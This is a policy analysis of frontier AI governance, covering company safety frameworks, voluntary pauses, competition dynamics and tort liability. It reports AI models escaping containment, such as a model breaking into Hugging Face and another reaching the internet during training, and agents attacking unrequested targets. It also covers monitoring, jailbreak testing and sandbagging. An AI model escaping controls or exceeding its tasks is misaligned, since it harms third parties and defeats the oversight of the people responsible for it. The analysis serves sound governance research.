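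Even a precise promise may not matter to buyers. MediaPost's *FTC Warns AI Companies To Keep Privacy Promises* reported that the FTC has warned AI companies to keep their commitments to customers, wherever they made them. But it is hard to show that a customer chose a product because its developer had promised a government to test whether its models can copy themselves. Such a test mostly protects third parties, who may never have heard of the promise.

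The FTC's priorities have also changed. In July 2025 the Trump administration told the agency to drop theories of liability that "unduly burden AI innovation". That December the FTC set aside an order against Rytr, the maker of an AI writing tool that users could have misused to produce fake reviews. *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) finds that the agency still pursues false claims about what AI products can do. Two recent cases involved a detector of AI-written text that was less accurate than its maker claimed and an advertising service that pretended to listen to people's conversations. None of the cases it covers involves a frontier developer's safety promise.

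A future commission could bring such a case, and the threat may make companies more careful about what they claim. They can also easily protect themselves by publicly withdrawing a promise before breaking it, since consumers can hardly be misled by a promise they know was withdrawn.

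## Safety frameworks that companies write for themselves

A safety framework sets out a procedure for keeping a general promise, such as the Seoul pledge to hold back a dangerous model. The developers of the strongest models wrote the most important frameworks: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

### How a framework works

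The company first chooses which dangers to track. OpenAI tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. OpenAI keeps a separate list of dangers that it does not yet understand or cannot test well, such as models that copy themselves or deliberately do badly on tests.

The company sets capability thresholds for each danger it tracks. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the "High" threshold needs adequate safeguards before release. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. An unreleased model can still do harm if it escapes or someone steals it.

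Staff then test the model. They have to try hard to bring out everything it can do, because a model that fails a badly prompted test may still help a determined criminal. If the model crosses a threshold, the company adds safeguards to stop users from getting dangerous help and to stop thieves from taking the model weights.

Senior managers decide whether the safeguards are good enough. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, leadership accepts or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the process. The company publishes its main findings when it releases the model.

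### Help with biological weapons, from test to release

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. The policy sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon that could do catastrophic damage. It crosses the higher one if a well-funded team could use it to develop a new weapon, with consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19, without recruiting any of the few hundred specialists in the world who could otherwise help.

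When Anthropic trains a model much more capable than its last one, its experts test how far the model could guide someone through making a weapon. The company's policy doesn't name particular tests or set a pass mark. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped specifying tests in advance because it argued that they could miss new dangers or be stricter than the real threshold. Its experts now make their case from all the evidence they have. This is probably better science, but nobody outside the company can tell beforehand which results would count as exceeding the threshold.

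If the model crosses the lower threshold, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as those it already uses, which it calls ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). This is one of the firmest promises in the policy. The protections include classifiers, programs that screen conversations and block dangerous ones, though vetted users can get exemptions. Anthropic also pays people who find jailbreaks and uses security controls to protect the model's weights.

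Anthropic has tested how well its biological weapons classifiers resist jailbreaks. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company built an automated system for finding jailbreaks and compared it with the reward programmes it ran for the classifiers between 20 April and 11 September 2026. Its goal was for the system to match or beat all the participants combined, and in October it concluded that the system had done so, almost three months before the deadline. This is useful evidence, though Anthropic both set the goal and judged the result.

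Above the higher threshold, Anthropic promises to apply the same kind of protection to more uses of the model and to give policymakers recommendations for detecting and responding to the threat. It thinks developers across the industry should go further and be able to argue convincingly that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to steal the model or reliably jailbreak it. This would probably require Security Level 4 on a scale from RAND, a research institute. Anthropic does not promise to reach that level on its own.

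The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether to approve any release that depends on it. Afterwards they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects a majority of the board. The board and the trust have to approve a risk report only if the company relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that its model adds little to the danger from rivals' models.

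Anthropic must publish a risk analysis when it releases the new model, because the model is much more capable than its predecessors. The company also publishes a longer Risk Report on all its models every three to six months.

The hard case is a model that crosses the threshold before its safeguards are ready. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm until its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Under version 3.4, Anthropic would "strongly consider" a pause, but it commits to a delay only for models that can automate AI research. That commitment would not cover a model that is dangerous only because of its biological knowledge.

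### The frameworks in force in late 2026

OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025, and the company has been rewriting it since August 2026. Google DeepMind published its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* in April 2026.

| | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, version 2 | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Thresholds** | Two for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, one for automated research | High and Critical, for biology and chemistry, cyberattacks and self-improvement | Critical Capability Levels, with earlier Tracked Capability Levels in some areas |
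| **Duty once a model crosses one** | Planned protections and a published assessment; a delay only in two situations | No release until safeguards are sufficient; at Critical, safeguards during development too | A plan to reduce the risk, with a security standard for misuse |
| **Outside review** | Compulsory in narrow cases | A pilot with four organizations, announced separately | "Where required or appropriate" |

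OpenAI's rule on release is the strictest in the table because it explicitly bars the release of a High model until the safeguards are sufficient. But OpenAI's leadership decides what is sufficient, and the Safety Advisory Group cannot stop a release the leadership wants. At Anthropic, too, the power to halt belongs to executives who are also responsible for the company's commercial success.

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework added tracked levels, which trigger an assessment before a model becomes critically dangerous. The company also raised its security standard for misuse risks to cover insiders and well-resourced criminal or terrorist groups, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. The new standard builds on RAND's Security Level 2, so it still falls well short of the Level 4 that Anthropic recommends for the most dangerous biological abilities.

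Meta and xAI also have frameworks, which METR included in its comparison of twelve companies. Meta's February 2025 framework set thresholds according to whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a model that gave no more help than existing tools would stay below them. Meta said it would stop development at the highest risk level. xAI's August 2025 framework said its models should answer fewer than one in twenty of the dangerous questions they are supposed to refuse. That figure is unusually easy for anyone with the questions to check, but it measures how often a model refuses, and a model that refuses 96% of the time could still give a persistent user a lot of dangerous information.

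Anthropic and OpenAI now address their legal duties in documents separate from their voluntary safety frameworks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models that fall under California's law or the EU's AI Act, and Anthropic refers to "separate compliance frameworks". The voluntary frameworks are therefore probably better evidence of what the companies would do without regulation than they would be if they also covered legal duties.

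### When a rival moves first

Anthropic justifies its weaker promise to pause by pointing to competition. It argues that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If a careful company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its chance to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic admits that this has not happened yet but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

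Whether a company should keep a promise to pause depends heavily on how its rivals would respond. If they would ignore the pause, the company would lose its influence and achieve very little. But if a pause would embarrass them into following, or persuade a government to act, dropping the promise in advance removes that pressure. Every company can also argue that its rivals would ignore a pause. If they all make that argument, one careless release could lead several companies to loosen their frameworks.

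In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* requires OpenAI to first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, ensure that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These conditions should slow a race to the bottom, but OpenAI judges whether it has met them, and the last one lets it weaken its safeguards as long as they stay slightly more protective than its rival's.

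Google DeepMind included a broader clause in the February 2025 version of its framework, warning that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other organizations adopted similar ones.

Anthropic's clauses run in the other direction, since they say when the company will be stricter. It promises to delay development and release as needed in two situations:

- It has a clear lead, with no rival about to develop a similar model. It must then have a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk.
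- Every rival with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of that kind. Anthropic must then reduce risk at least as much as they do.

Anthropic's two commitments to delay will probably rarely bind the company. Neither covers a close race against at least one careless rival, when a promise to delay would be hardest to keep. Both also require good evidence about models that rivals may be keeping secret, and Anthropic warns that it will often lack the information to know whether the commitments apply.

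The two promises apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as models that cross its threshold for automated AI research. The threshold may already matter. According to a Financial Times story cited in Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), Anthropic said in November 2026 that it had activated part of its policy. The Future of Life Institute criticized the company at the time for racing towards AI that can build itself, which suggests that the activated part concerns automated research.

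### What the companies have changed

Anthropic has published nine versions of its safety policy since September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed in the first version to pausing if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

A year later the company checked its own record. In a public log, Anthropic (2026) lists four lapses:

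- It finished one round of tests three days late.
- It replaced some tests of autonomy without updating the policy.
- Some tests left out basic ways of improving a model's answers, such as letting it reason step by step.
- In one area, it did not design its tests to establish the sixfold safety margin that the policy called for.

Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk. In version 2.0 it responded to two of them by relaxing the rules, extending the interval between rounds of tests from three months to six and replacing the sixfold margin with informal estimates. In March 2025 it also dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before its models reached the level below.

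Anthropic made the largest change to its safety framework in February 2026, with version 3.0. It separated what it would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do, and dropped its promise to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever others did. In return, it promised two new kinds of publication. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals, which Anthropic grades itself on but does not treat as firm commitments. Risk Reports explain why the company thinks the benefits of its models justify the dangers.

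The four updates since then have tightened some requirements and loosened others. In April Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to demand an outside review and to approve the reviewers. In July the company stopped requiring that everyone with regular clearance see the unredacted Risk Reports and set a minimum of 200 employees instead, but it also began requiring the public version to disclose every redaction.

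The threshold for automated research has moved the most. One way for a model to cross it is to double the pace of AI progress. If bigger machines and better methods together normally give developers the equivalent of nine times more computing power each year, doubling the pace means getting two years' growth in one, or 81 times more (9 × 9). In July 2026 Anthropic specified that the pace itself has to rise. If AI does most of the research but progress stays level because computing power is growing more slowly, the model would not cross the threshold by this route, even if progress would have collapsed without it. Anthropic argues that the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway improvement, and it concedes that this has been hard to define.

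OpenAI published its first framework in December 2023 and rebuilt it in April 2025 around two levels, High and Critical. One critic, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found it unclear whether a model reaches the new High threshold for biology by helping 0.01% of novices create a weapon or only by helping all of them. OpenAI announced another rewrite in August 2026. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that most of the document still dated from 2023 and that the company thought it no longer fitted the systems it was building.

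### Learning or retreat

The argument that companies revised their frameworks because they had learned more is strong for the changes to testing. Nobody in 2023 knew how to measure whether a model could help build a weapon, and a company that had kept its first methods would now be running bad tests. Anthropic says the three-month interval between tests led its teams to test often rather than well. Some revisions also made the rules stricter. Google DeepMind raised its security standard, and Anthropic's executives voluntarily gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust more powers.

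There is a strong case for calling a change a retreat when a company drops a demanding promise without finding a technical fault in it. Anthropic changed its view of what a pause would achieve if its competitors did not pause too, but it found no new reason to think that inadequate safeguards were acceptable. Its argument about competitors may be good, but it was also available in 2023, when the company made the promise.

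The timing of a rule change can help show whether a company is learning or retreating. A retreating company will tend to change its rules as its models approach a threshold, while a learning company should change them at other times too. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross the threshold for automated research then in force, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its safety framework replaced the whole scheme.

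There is an innocent explanation for the change, since a threshold that experts can no longer apply needs replacing, but it looks bad because it also freed Anthropic from a duty. The company had, however, published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, even though the rule requiring a similar analysis had not yet taken effect.

A better test would be to apply the old rules to each new model. After rewriting its framework, a company could publish whether the previous version would have allowed its next release and, if not, why the new one does. If the old rules would have allowed every release, the public has lost no protection so far. If they would have blocked one, outsiders could judge the company's reasons for the change. It also matters whether the new rule is as easy to check as the old one. A published argument might adequately replace a fixed list of tests if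 it is detailed enough. But replacing "we will not deploy" with "we would strongly consider pausing" is inadequate, because no later conduct could break the new promise.

On this evidence, Anthropic's changes to testing look mostly like learning, but its change to the promise to pause is a retreat, even if the company made it for sincere reasons. OpenAI's adjustment clause is a smaller retreat, because OpenAI must announce whenever it uses the clause.

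### OpenAI's safety cases and reviews between stages

Two events in the summer of 2026 prompted OpenAI's latest rewrite of its safety framework, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). An unreleased model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early evidence suggested that another model, Astra, might have reached the framework's Critical level for cyberattack capability.

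OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped because, as Constantin reports, it had underestimated what the model could do. This is a serious weakness in any system of thresholds, because a single underestimate of a model's ability can both create a danger and remove the safeguards against it. OpenAI then made monitoring compulsory during reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for all models above a certain capability level. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed and is supposed to raise an alert within 30 minutes.

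In September OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical, the first model to get this rating. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that, with the right tools, the model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The rating required stronger safeguards. This is evidence in favour of frameworks, because a company that only wanted an easy release had good reason to rate the model High instead.

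OpenAI has also begun to build safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as an organized argument, able to withstand challenge, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. If a company uses a threshold, it adds safeguards once tests show that a model is dangerous, so a missing test can mean that needed safeguards are not added. A safety case instead requires the company to show that it is safe to continue, and a missing test leaves part of that argument unsupported.

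OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that a company should have to write structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. The documentation should cover technical safeguards, working practices and investigations of incidents in which a model misbehaved. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new abilities emerge as models grow.

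OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and release to the public. The company requires a review before a model moves from one stage to the next. During research, models train without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. The review before staff use fills a gap in frameworks that concentrate on release, because employees may give a model access to valuable code and systems months before customers can use it.

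The part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) on misaligned models is a long argument of this kind. It makes eight claims, including that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that the company has considered the right threats. Anthropic rates some protections highly and others less so. It judges that if a model were misaligned across the board and nobody had noticed, catastrophic harm would be only "somewhat likely to be mitigated". It also lists reasons why it could be wrong, such as that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. A sceptical expert can attack each claim separately, which is impossible with a bare statement that a model passed.

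OpenAI and Anthropic each write their own safety arguments and decide whether to accept them, whereas in nuclear power a regulator can reject a safety case.

### Outside reviewers and ratings

Anthropic lets outside reviewers read a nearly complete version of a Risk Report. They have 30 days to comment and can publish disagreements if they keep confidential details secret. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and should not depend entirely on work from AI companies. But a review is compulsory only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one, or if the report covers a model that crosses the automated research threshold and the public version leaves out important information. The trust can request a review on any subject, including biological weapons, so its power matters more than the automatic requirement.

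A different outside firm checks about once a year whether Anthropic followed its own procedures. It does not judge whether the decisions were right, so a company that followed a weak policy would pass.

OpenAI announced its own arrangement in November 2026. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce will examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. The assessors work on site in a secure environment and can talk to employees, under rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. This access could let them find problems that no published report would reveal. The arrangement is still a pilot, and OpenAI could end it.

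METR, another outside reviewer, sorts the twelve frameworks by the elements they share, such as capability thresholds, but does not score them. Stelling and colleagues gave the same frameworks a median score of 18%, which partly reflects a demanding comparison with aviation and nuclear power, which had decades and many accidents to learn from.

The frameworks also change faster than the ratings. METR's comparison covers Anthropic's version 2.2 and Google DeepMind's version 3.0, both now out of date. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 index is more recent, and its panel of reviewers grades the companies' conduct as well as their documents. The index reports that four leading developers had weakened or dropped their pledges to pause, which is consistent with the changes in Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks.

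### The same company in every role

The company that sells the model also sets the standard, runs the tests, judges the results and can rewrite the framework. This is like letting a carmaker run the laboratory that decides whether its brakes can go on sale. The carmaker's engineers may be honest and better informed than anyone else, but buyers would have no independent confirmation that the brakes are safe.

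Suppose a new model's results on biological weapons are ambiguous. Some experts think it has crossed the higher threshold, and others think the test was too easy. A rival has just released a better model, and each week of delay costs millions of dollars. An executive can approve the release without lying, just by finding the reassuring experts slightly more convincing. Because the policy sets no pass mark, nobody can prove that the executive was wrong.

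Anthropic has some safeguards against this. At least 200 employees see the complete Risk Report, staff can report violations anonymously, and the company has promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns in public. The board must approve changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and Anthropic publishes each change. These measures make it hard to break the policy secretly, but they do much less to prevent the company from openly deciding to accept more risk, which it can do by following the amendment procedure.

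Honest mistakes are even harder to catch. OpenAI apparently believed that the model that broke into Hugging Face did not need monitoring, and the company's framework gave no outsider the power to require it.

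## Voluntary pauses and the pressure of competition

Pausing is probably the most expensive step a developer can take under its safety framework. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both held back work on their strongest models although no law required it, so their decisions are good evidence on whether a company will bear a real cost for safety.

| | OpenAI, summer | OpenAI, September | Anthropic, winter |
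|---|---|---|---|
| **When** | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | 20 September to 1 October | November to January, announced on 30 November |
| **Trigger** | The break-in at Hugging Face, and early signs that Astra had dangerous hacking abilities | A research model gained limited internet access | No particular incident |
| **What stopped** | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Training and evaluation of the most capable models | Pretraining of the next model |

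### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI announced its first pause after the fact. Immediately after the Hugging Face break-in, it had stopped frontier models in its research clusters from doing any work that let them run code or use tools with internet access. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks while it strengthened its research systems and extended its monitoring. The company gave no exact dates, but *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) places the first halt in July.

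The interruption was greater than "two weeks" suggests. On 18 August, OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and many other jobs were waiting to move to more secure systems. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure.

On 20 September a research model got past OpenAI's network restrictions during training and reached the public internet. OpenAI's safety case had assumed this could not happen. The company stopped that training run and later paused all training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models. It would resume once it had confirmed the fix and attacked the system again to look for other gaps, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026).

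OpenAI dates this pause from 20 September to 1 October, a period of eleven days. But Condon reported that the decision to halt development came around 25 September, so the wider halt probably lasted about six days. The decision came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on US government websites over the summer, so embarrassment may have contributed to it, along with the security gap.

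Fear of fines probably explains little of this. Halting work on its best models almost certainly cost OpenAI far more than California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation, and Europe's larger fines may be rare.

### Anthropic's delay

Days before OpenAI's August announcement, Anthropic cited a 186-page risk report and argued that it did not have to pause its most capable models as long as its safeguards held, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. But by early September it had paused some training too, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*.

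On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced a longer delay. The company had moved its next model's pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, from November to January. It wanted at least six more weeks to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment (how reliably it behaves as people intend). Amodei said that no safety or security incident had caused the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*).

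Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical staff to safety work, including several of its most senior capabilities leaders. They come from the pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (running finished models) teams, as Rojas (2026) explains in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. The company has paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improve, which has delayed some launches.

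The most novel step is a 14-day wait between when Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier and when it uses that model for research on more capable successors, as Constantin reports. A fixed wait matters more as development speeds up. An extra 14 days lengthens a 90-day cycle between models by about 16%, but would double the cycle if AI researchers cut it to 14 days. Anthropic can still use older models for research during the wait, and it decides which models count as advancing the frontier.

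In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei described most of these steps as "experiments or individual actions rather than permanent commitments". Anthropic could therefore drop the 14-day wait at any time without breaking a commitment.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic led by three months, the delay would use up almost half of its lead. But Anthropic is still selling its current models, and outsiders cannot easily confirm that it would have been ready to start pretraining in November. A company that was already behind schedule could make the same announcement, although nothing suggests that Anthropic did so. The staff transfers are better evidence of sacrifice, because moving senior people off capability work will probably slow the company beyond January. Anthropic announced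 these measures eleven days after what Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, describes as the largest stock market debut on record.

### What Amodei wants made law

Amodei gave his reasons for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He argued that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer because models were increasingly helping to build their successors. He was also alarmed by the Hugging Face break-in, in which a swarm of agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the entire internet.

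He thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn from them how advanced AI might go wrong. Researchers can now learn a great deal about this from current models. He still opposes a complete stop because he expects great benefits from AI and does not want authoritarian states to build it first.

His November essay proposes a federal law with five elements:

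- companies assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using one internally
- government agencies, or organizations they license, carry out compulsory tests
- independent evaluators work inside each company with "employee-like access"
- a speed limit prevents AI from improving itself without human guidance
- the government blocks the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security

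Deutscher (2026) adds in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* that the auditors would stage cyberattacks to test how well a company protects its model weights.

Anthropic can take many of these steps itself, but one reason to ask for a law is that a single company's caution does not slow its rivals. The companies could agree on common limits, but Amodei warned that some forms of coordination would be "legally challenging" and need government support. An agreement between competitors to hold back their products may break competition law even if its purpose is safety. Amodei also argued that without embedded evaluators, the public will find it hard to trust what AI companies say about safety.

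He wants the federal law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states can go further in most areas, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). This is a stronger position than that of the draft bill Anthropic was circulating in October, which would have overridden some state laws.

### How rivals and critics responded

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each threshold. They also argued that a company holding back alone can lose ground, so they want rivals to adopt the same standards.

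Elon Musk, whose company develops the Grok models, had also called for slower development in September. Huamani and Chan (2026) noted in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that the companies could in theory slow down at any time, but that competition, profit and opposition from President Trump stood in the way. After OpenAI's September pause, Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". As Constantin pointed out, the day before Anthropic announced its delay, Google DeepMind credited its Gemini model's latest leap to self-improvement, the process that Amodei's speed limit would restrain.

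Amodei believes that competition can also spread good practices, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. In a recent case that fits his account, Anthropic promised in September to admit embedded evaluators, and OpenAI announced its own pilot in November. But an agreement backed by the White House had recommended similar steps in the meantime, so Anthropic's example may not have prompted OpenAI's pilot.

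Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asked why the industry should be allowed to police itself. He agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares. This is a fair reason for suspicion, because a rule that slows everyone equally preserves the leader's position. Anthropic's later delay partly relieves that suspicion, because a company that slows down alone gives its rivals time to catch up.

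The writer Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's safety practices are "woefully inadequate" even if they are the best in the industry. If he is right, a company that stays in front to set a good example also speeds up the race and leads its rivals to copy a standard that is too low. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) supports Amodei's call for rules that add to state law and liability instead of replacing them.

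### The race as a two-company game

A simple game shows how competition can prevent a slowdown that everyone would prefer. Two companies each choose whether to slow down or race, without knowing what the other will do. Higher numbers are better, and company A's result comes first.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B slows, A gets 3 by slowing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by slowing and 2 by racing. A does better by racing whatever B does, so racing is its dominant strategy. B faces the same choice, so both race and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had slowed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

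Now suppose that if either company races, an accident or a public backlash reduces each company's payoff by 2.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | −1, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

The danger makes cooperation possible, because if B slows, A now does better by slowing too, getting 3 instead of 2. Neither company gains by breaking away, so slowing together has become stable. But cooperation isn't guaranteed. If B races, A gets −1 by slowing and 0 by racing, so racing together is stable as well.

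Whether A should slow depends on how likely it thinks B is to slow. Call that probability *p*. On average, slowing gives A 3*p* − (1 − *p*), or 4*p* − 1, while racing gives it 2*p*. Slowing is better only if *p* is more than one half.

More competitors make this harder. Suppose A has four rivals, any one of them could do the same damage by racing, and A thinks each has an independent 80% chance of slowing. The chance that all four slow is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. With the same payoffs, A should race even though it trusts each rival fairly well.

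Verification can raise that trust. Outsiders cannot see whether a company has quietly resumed training, but an embedded evaluator could. Amodei therefore calls such evaluators the key step in making a slowdown verifiable. Verification also reduces the reward for cheating, because if A learns within days that B has resumed training, A can resume too, leaving B only a few days ahead. This works only if the evaluators can report what they find and every serious competitor lets them in.

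The size of the loss matters too, and a company counts only the part it expects to bear. Suppose a race does enormous damage to the public but lowers each company's payoff by only 0.5. Racing then gives A 3.5 instead of 3 if B slows, and 1.5 instead of 0.5 if B races, so racing is dominant again, however much the public suffers.

The second table also assumes that a second racing company adds nothing to the damage done by the first. If each racing company lowers both companies' payoffs by 2, A gets −1 by slowing while B races and −2 by racing too. Slowing is then the better choice whatever B does. Companies that say their restraint would be pointless while others race are assuming that their own models would add little to the danger. That is hard to believe of a model that can break into other companies' systems.

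### What the pauses prove

The pauses show that AI companies sometimes hold back without a legal order. OpenAI twice stopped valuable work, and Anthropic delayed its next model although no accident had forced it to. But OpenAI's pauses were short, and Anthropic's is so far planned to last weeks. Each company chose what to stop and kept the power to restart it. The prospect of new laws may also have encouraged the pauses, so they do not show exactly what either company would do in the no-regulation baseline.

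OpenAI's pauses are also roughly what one would expect from a company that still intends to beat its competitors. A developer whose models attack other companies faces lawsuits and scandal whatever its rivals do, so pausing briefly to fix the problem can be in its interest. Neither company has yet faced the much harder test of slowing down for as long as a danger lasts while competitors pull ahead.

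Short pauses may still have been long enough. Engineers who find a gap in a containment system need time to close it and check their work, and staying paused for months after that would add nothing. OpenAI's September pause fits this description well, because the company named the problem and said what it had to do before resuming.

The case is weaker for the summer pause. By 18 August OpenAI had begun adding controls to isolate risky work from the internet, but about a month later a model got through. A longer pause might not have exposed that gap, because some faults appear only when a system is running. Still, OpenAI had judged its systems safe enough to continue and didn't need anyone outside the company to agree.

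Anthropic's delay has a broader purpose, so it is harder to say when it has lasted long enough. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two to work on alignment, before models reached critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Six weeks is between 6% and 12% of that time.

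## How tort law would hold a developer liable

OpenAI and Anthropic decided for themselves when to pause and when to start again. A company has much less control over a tort lawsuit, because an injured stranger can bring one and a judge sets the standard of care.

### What a victim has to prove

Someone who sues for negligence has to prove four things:

- The company owed the victim a duty of care.
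- It breached that duty by taking less than reasonable care.
- The breach caused the injury.
- The victim suffered a kind of damage that the law recognizes, usually bodily injury or damage to property.

In an example from van der Merwe and colleagues, a user tells a model to make money, and the model hacks into bank accounts, which neither the user nor the developer intended. The developer probably owed the account holders a duty of care, because it could arguably have foreseen this kind of behaviour. The account holders would still have to show that the developer failed to take a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the theft. If the model had interfered with an election instead, voters would struggle to identify an injury that tort law recognises.

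The best-known test for breach comes from Learned Hand, an American judge who decided a case in 1947 about a barge that broke loose while nobody was aboard. Under Hand's rule, a company is careless if it leaves out a precaution whose burden (*B*) is less than the probability of the harm (*P*) times the size of the loss (*L*):

*B* < *P* × *L*

Suppose a developer is about to test how well a model can hack, and an escape would do $400 million of damage to other people's computers. A second layer of isolation around the test would cost $3 million and reduce the chance of an escape from 2% to 0.5%. *P* is the reduction in risk, here 1.5 percentage points, so the layer would prevent an expected loss of $6 million. Leaving it out is negligent because it costs less than the loss it would prevent. A third layer, also costing $3 million, would reduce the chance from 0.5% to 0.1%. It would prevent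 an expected loss of only $1.6 million, so the developer can reasonably do without it.

*P* is hard to estimate. Nobody has good statistics on escaping models, so each side could find an expert to support its figure. If the chance of an escape was 0.5% without the second layer, and the layer removed three-quarters of that risk, it would prevent an expected loss of only $1.5 million, and leaving it out would be reasonable.

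Courts therefore look for more practical signs of carelessness. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, they often treat the breach of a safety statute as strong evidence of negligence, and give similar weight to a company's failure to follow its industry's standards. A voluntary safety framework can thus matter in court, because a victim can point to a test that rivals run and the defendant skipped. Following weak industry standards is not a complete defence. In 1932 Hand held tugboat owners liable for not carrying working radios, even though few tugs had them, reasoning that a whole industry can be careless.

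### Negligence, defective products and dynamite

Product liability is a separate set of rules for people who make and sell goods. A victim typically claims that the design was defective or that the maker failed to warn of a danger. The parents in *Raine v. OpenAI*, whose 16-year-old son died by suicide, make both claims in their *First Amended Complaint*. They argue that ChatGPT did not perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). Van der Merwe and colleagues describe product liability as a mixture, with some rules that resemble negligence and large differences between states, although lawyers often call it "strict".

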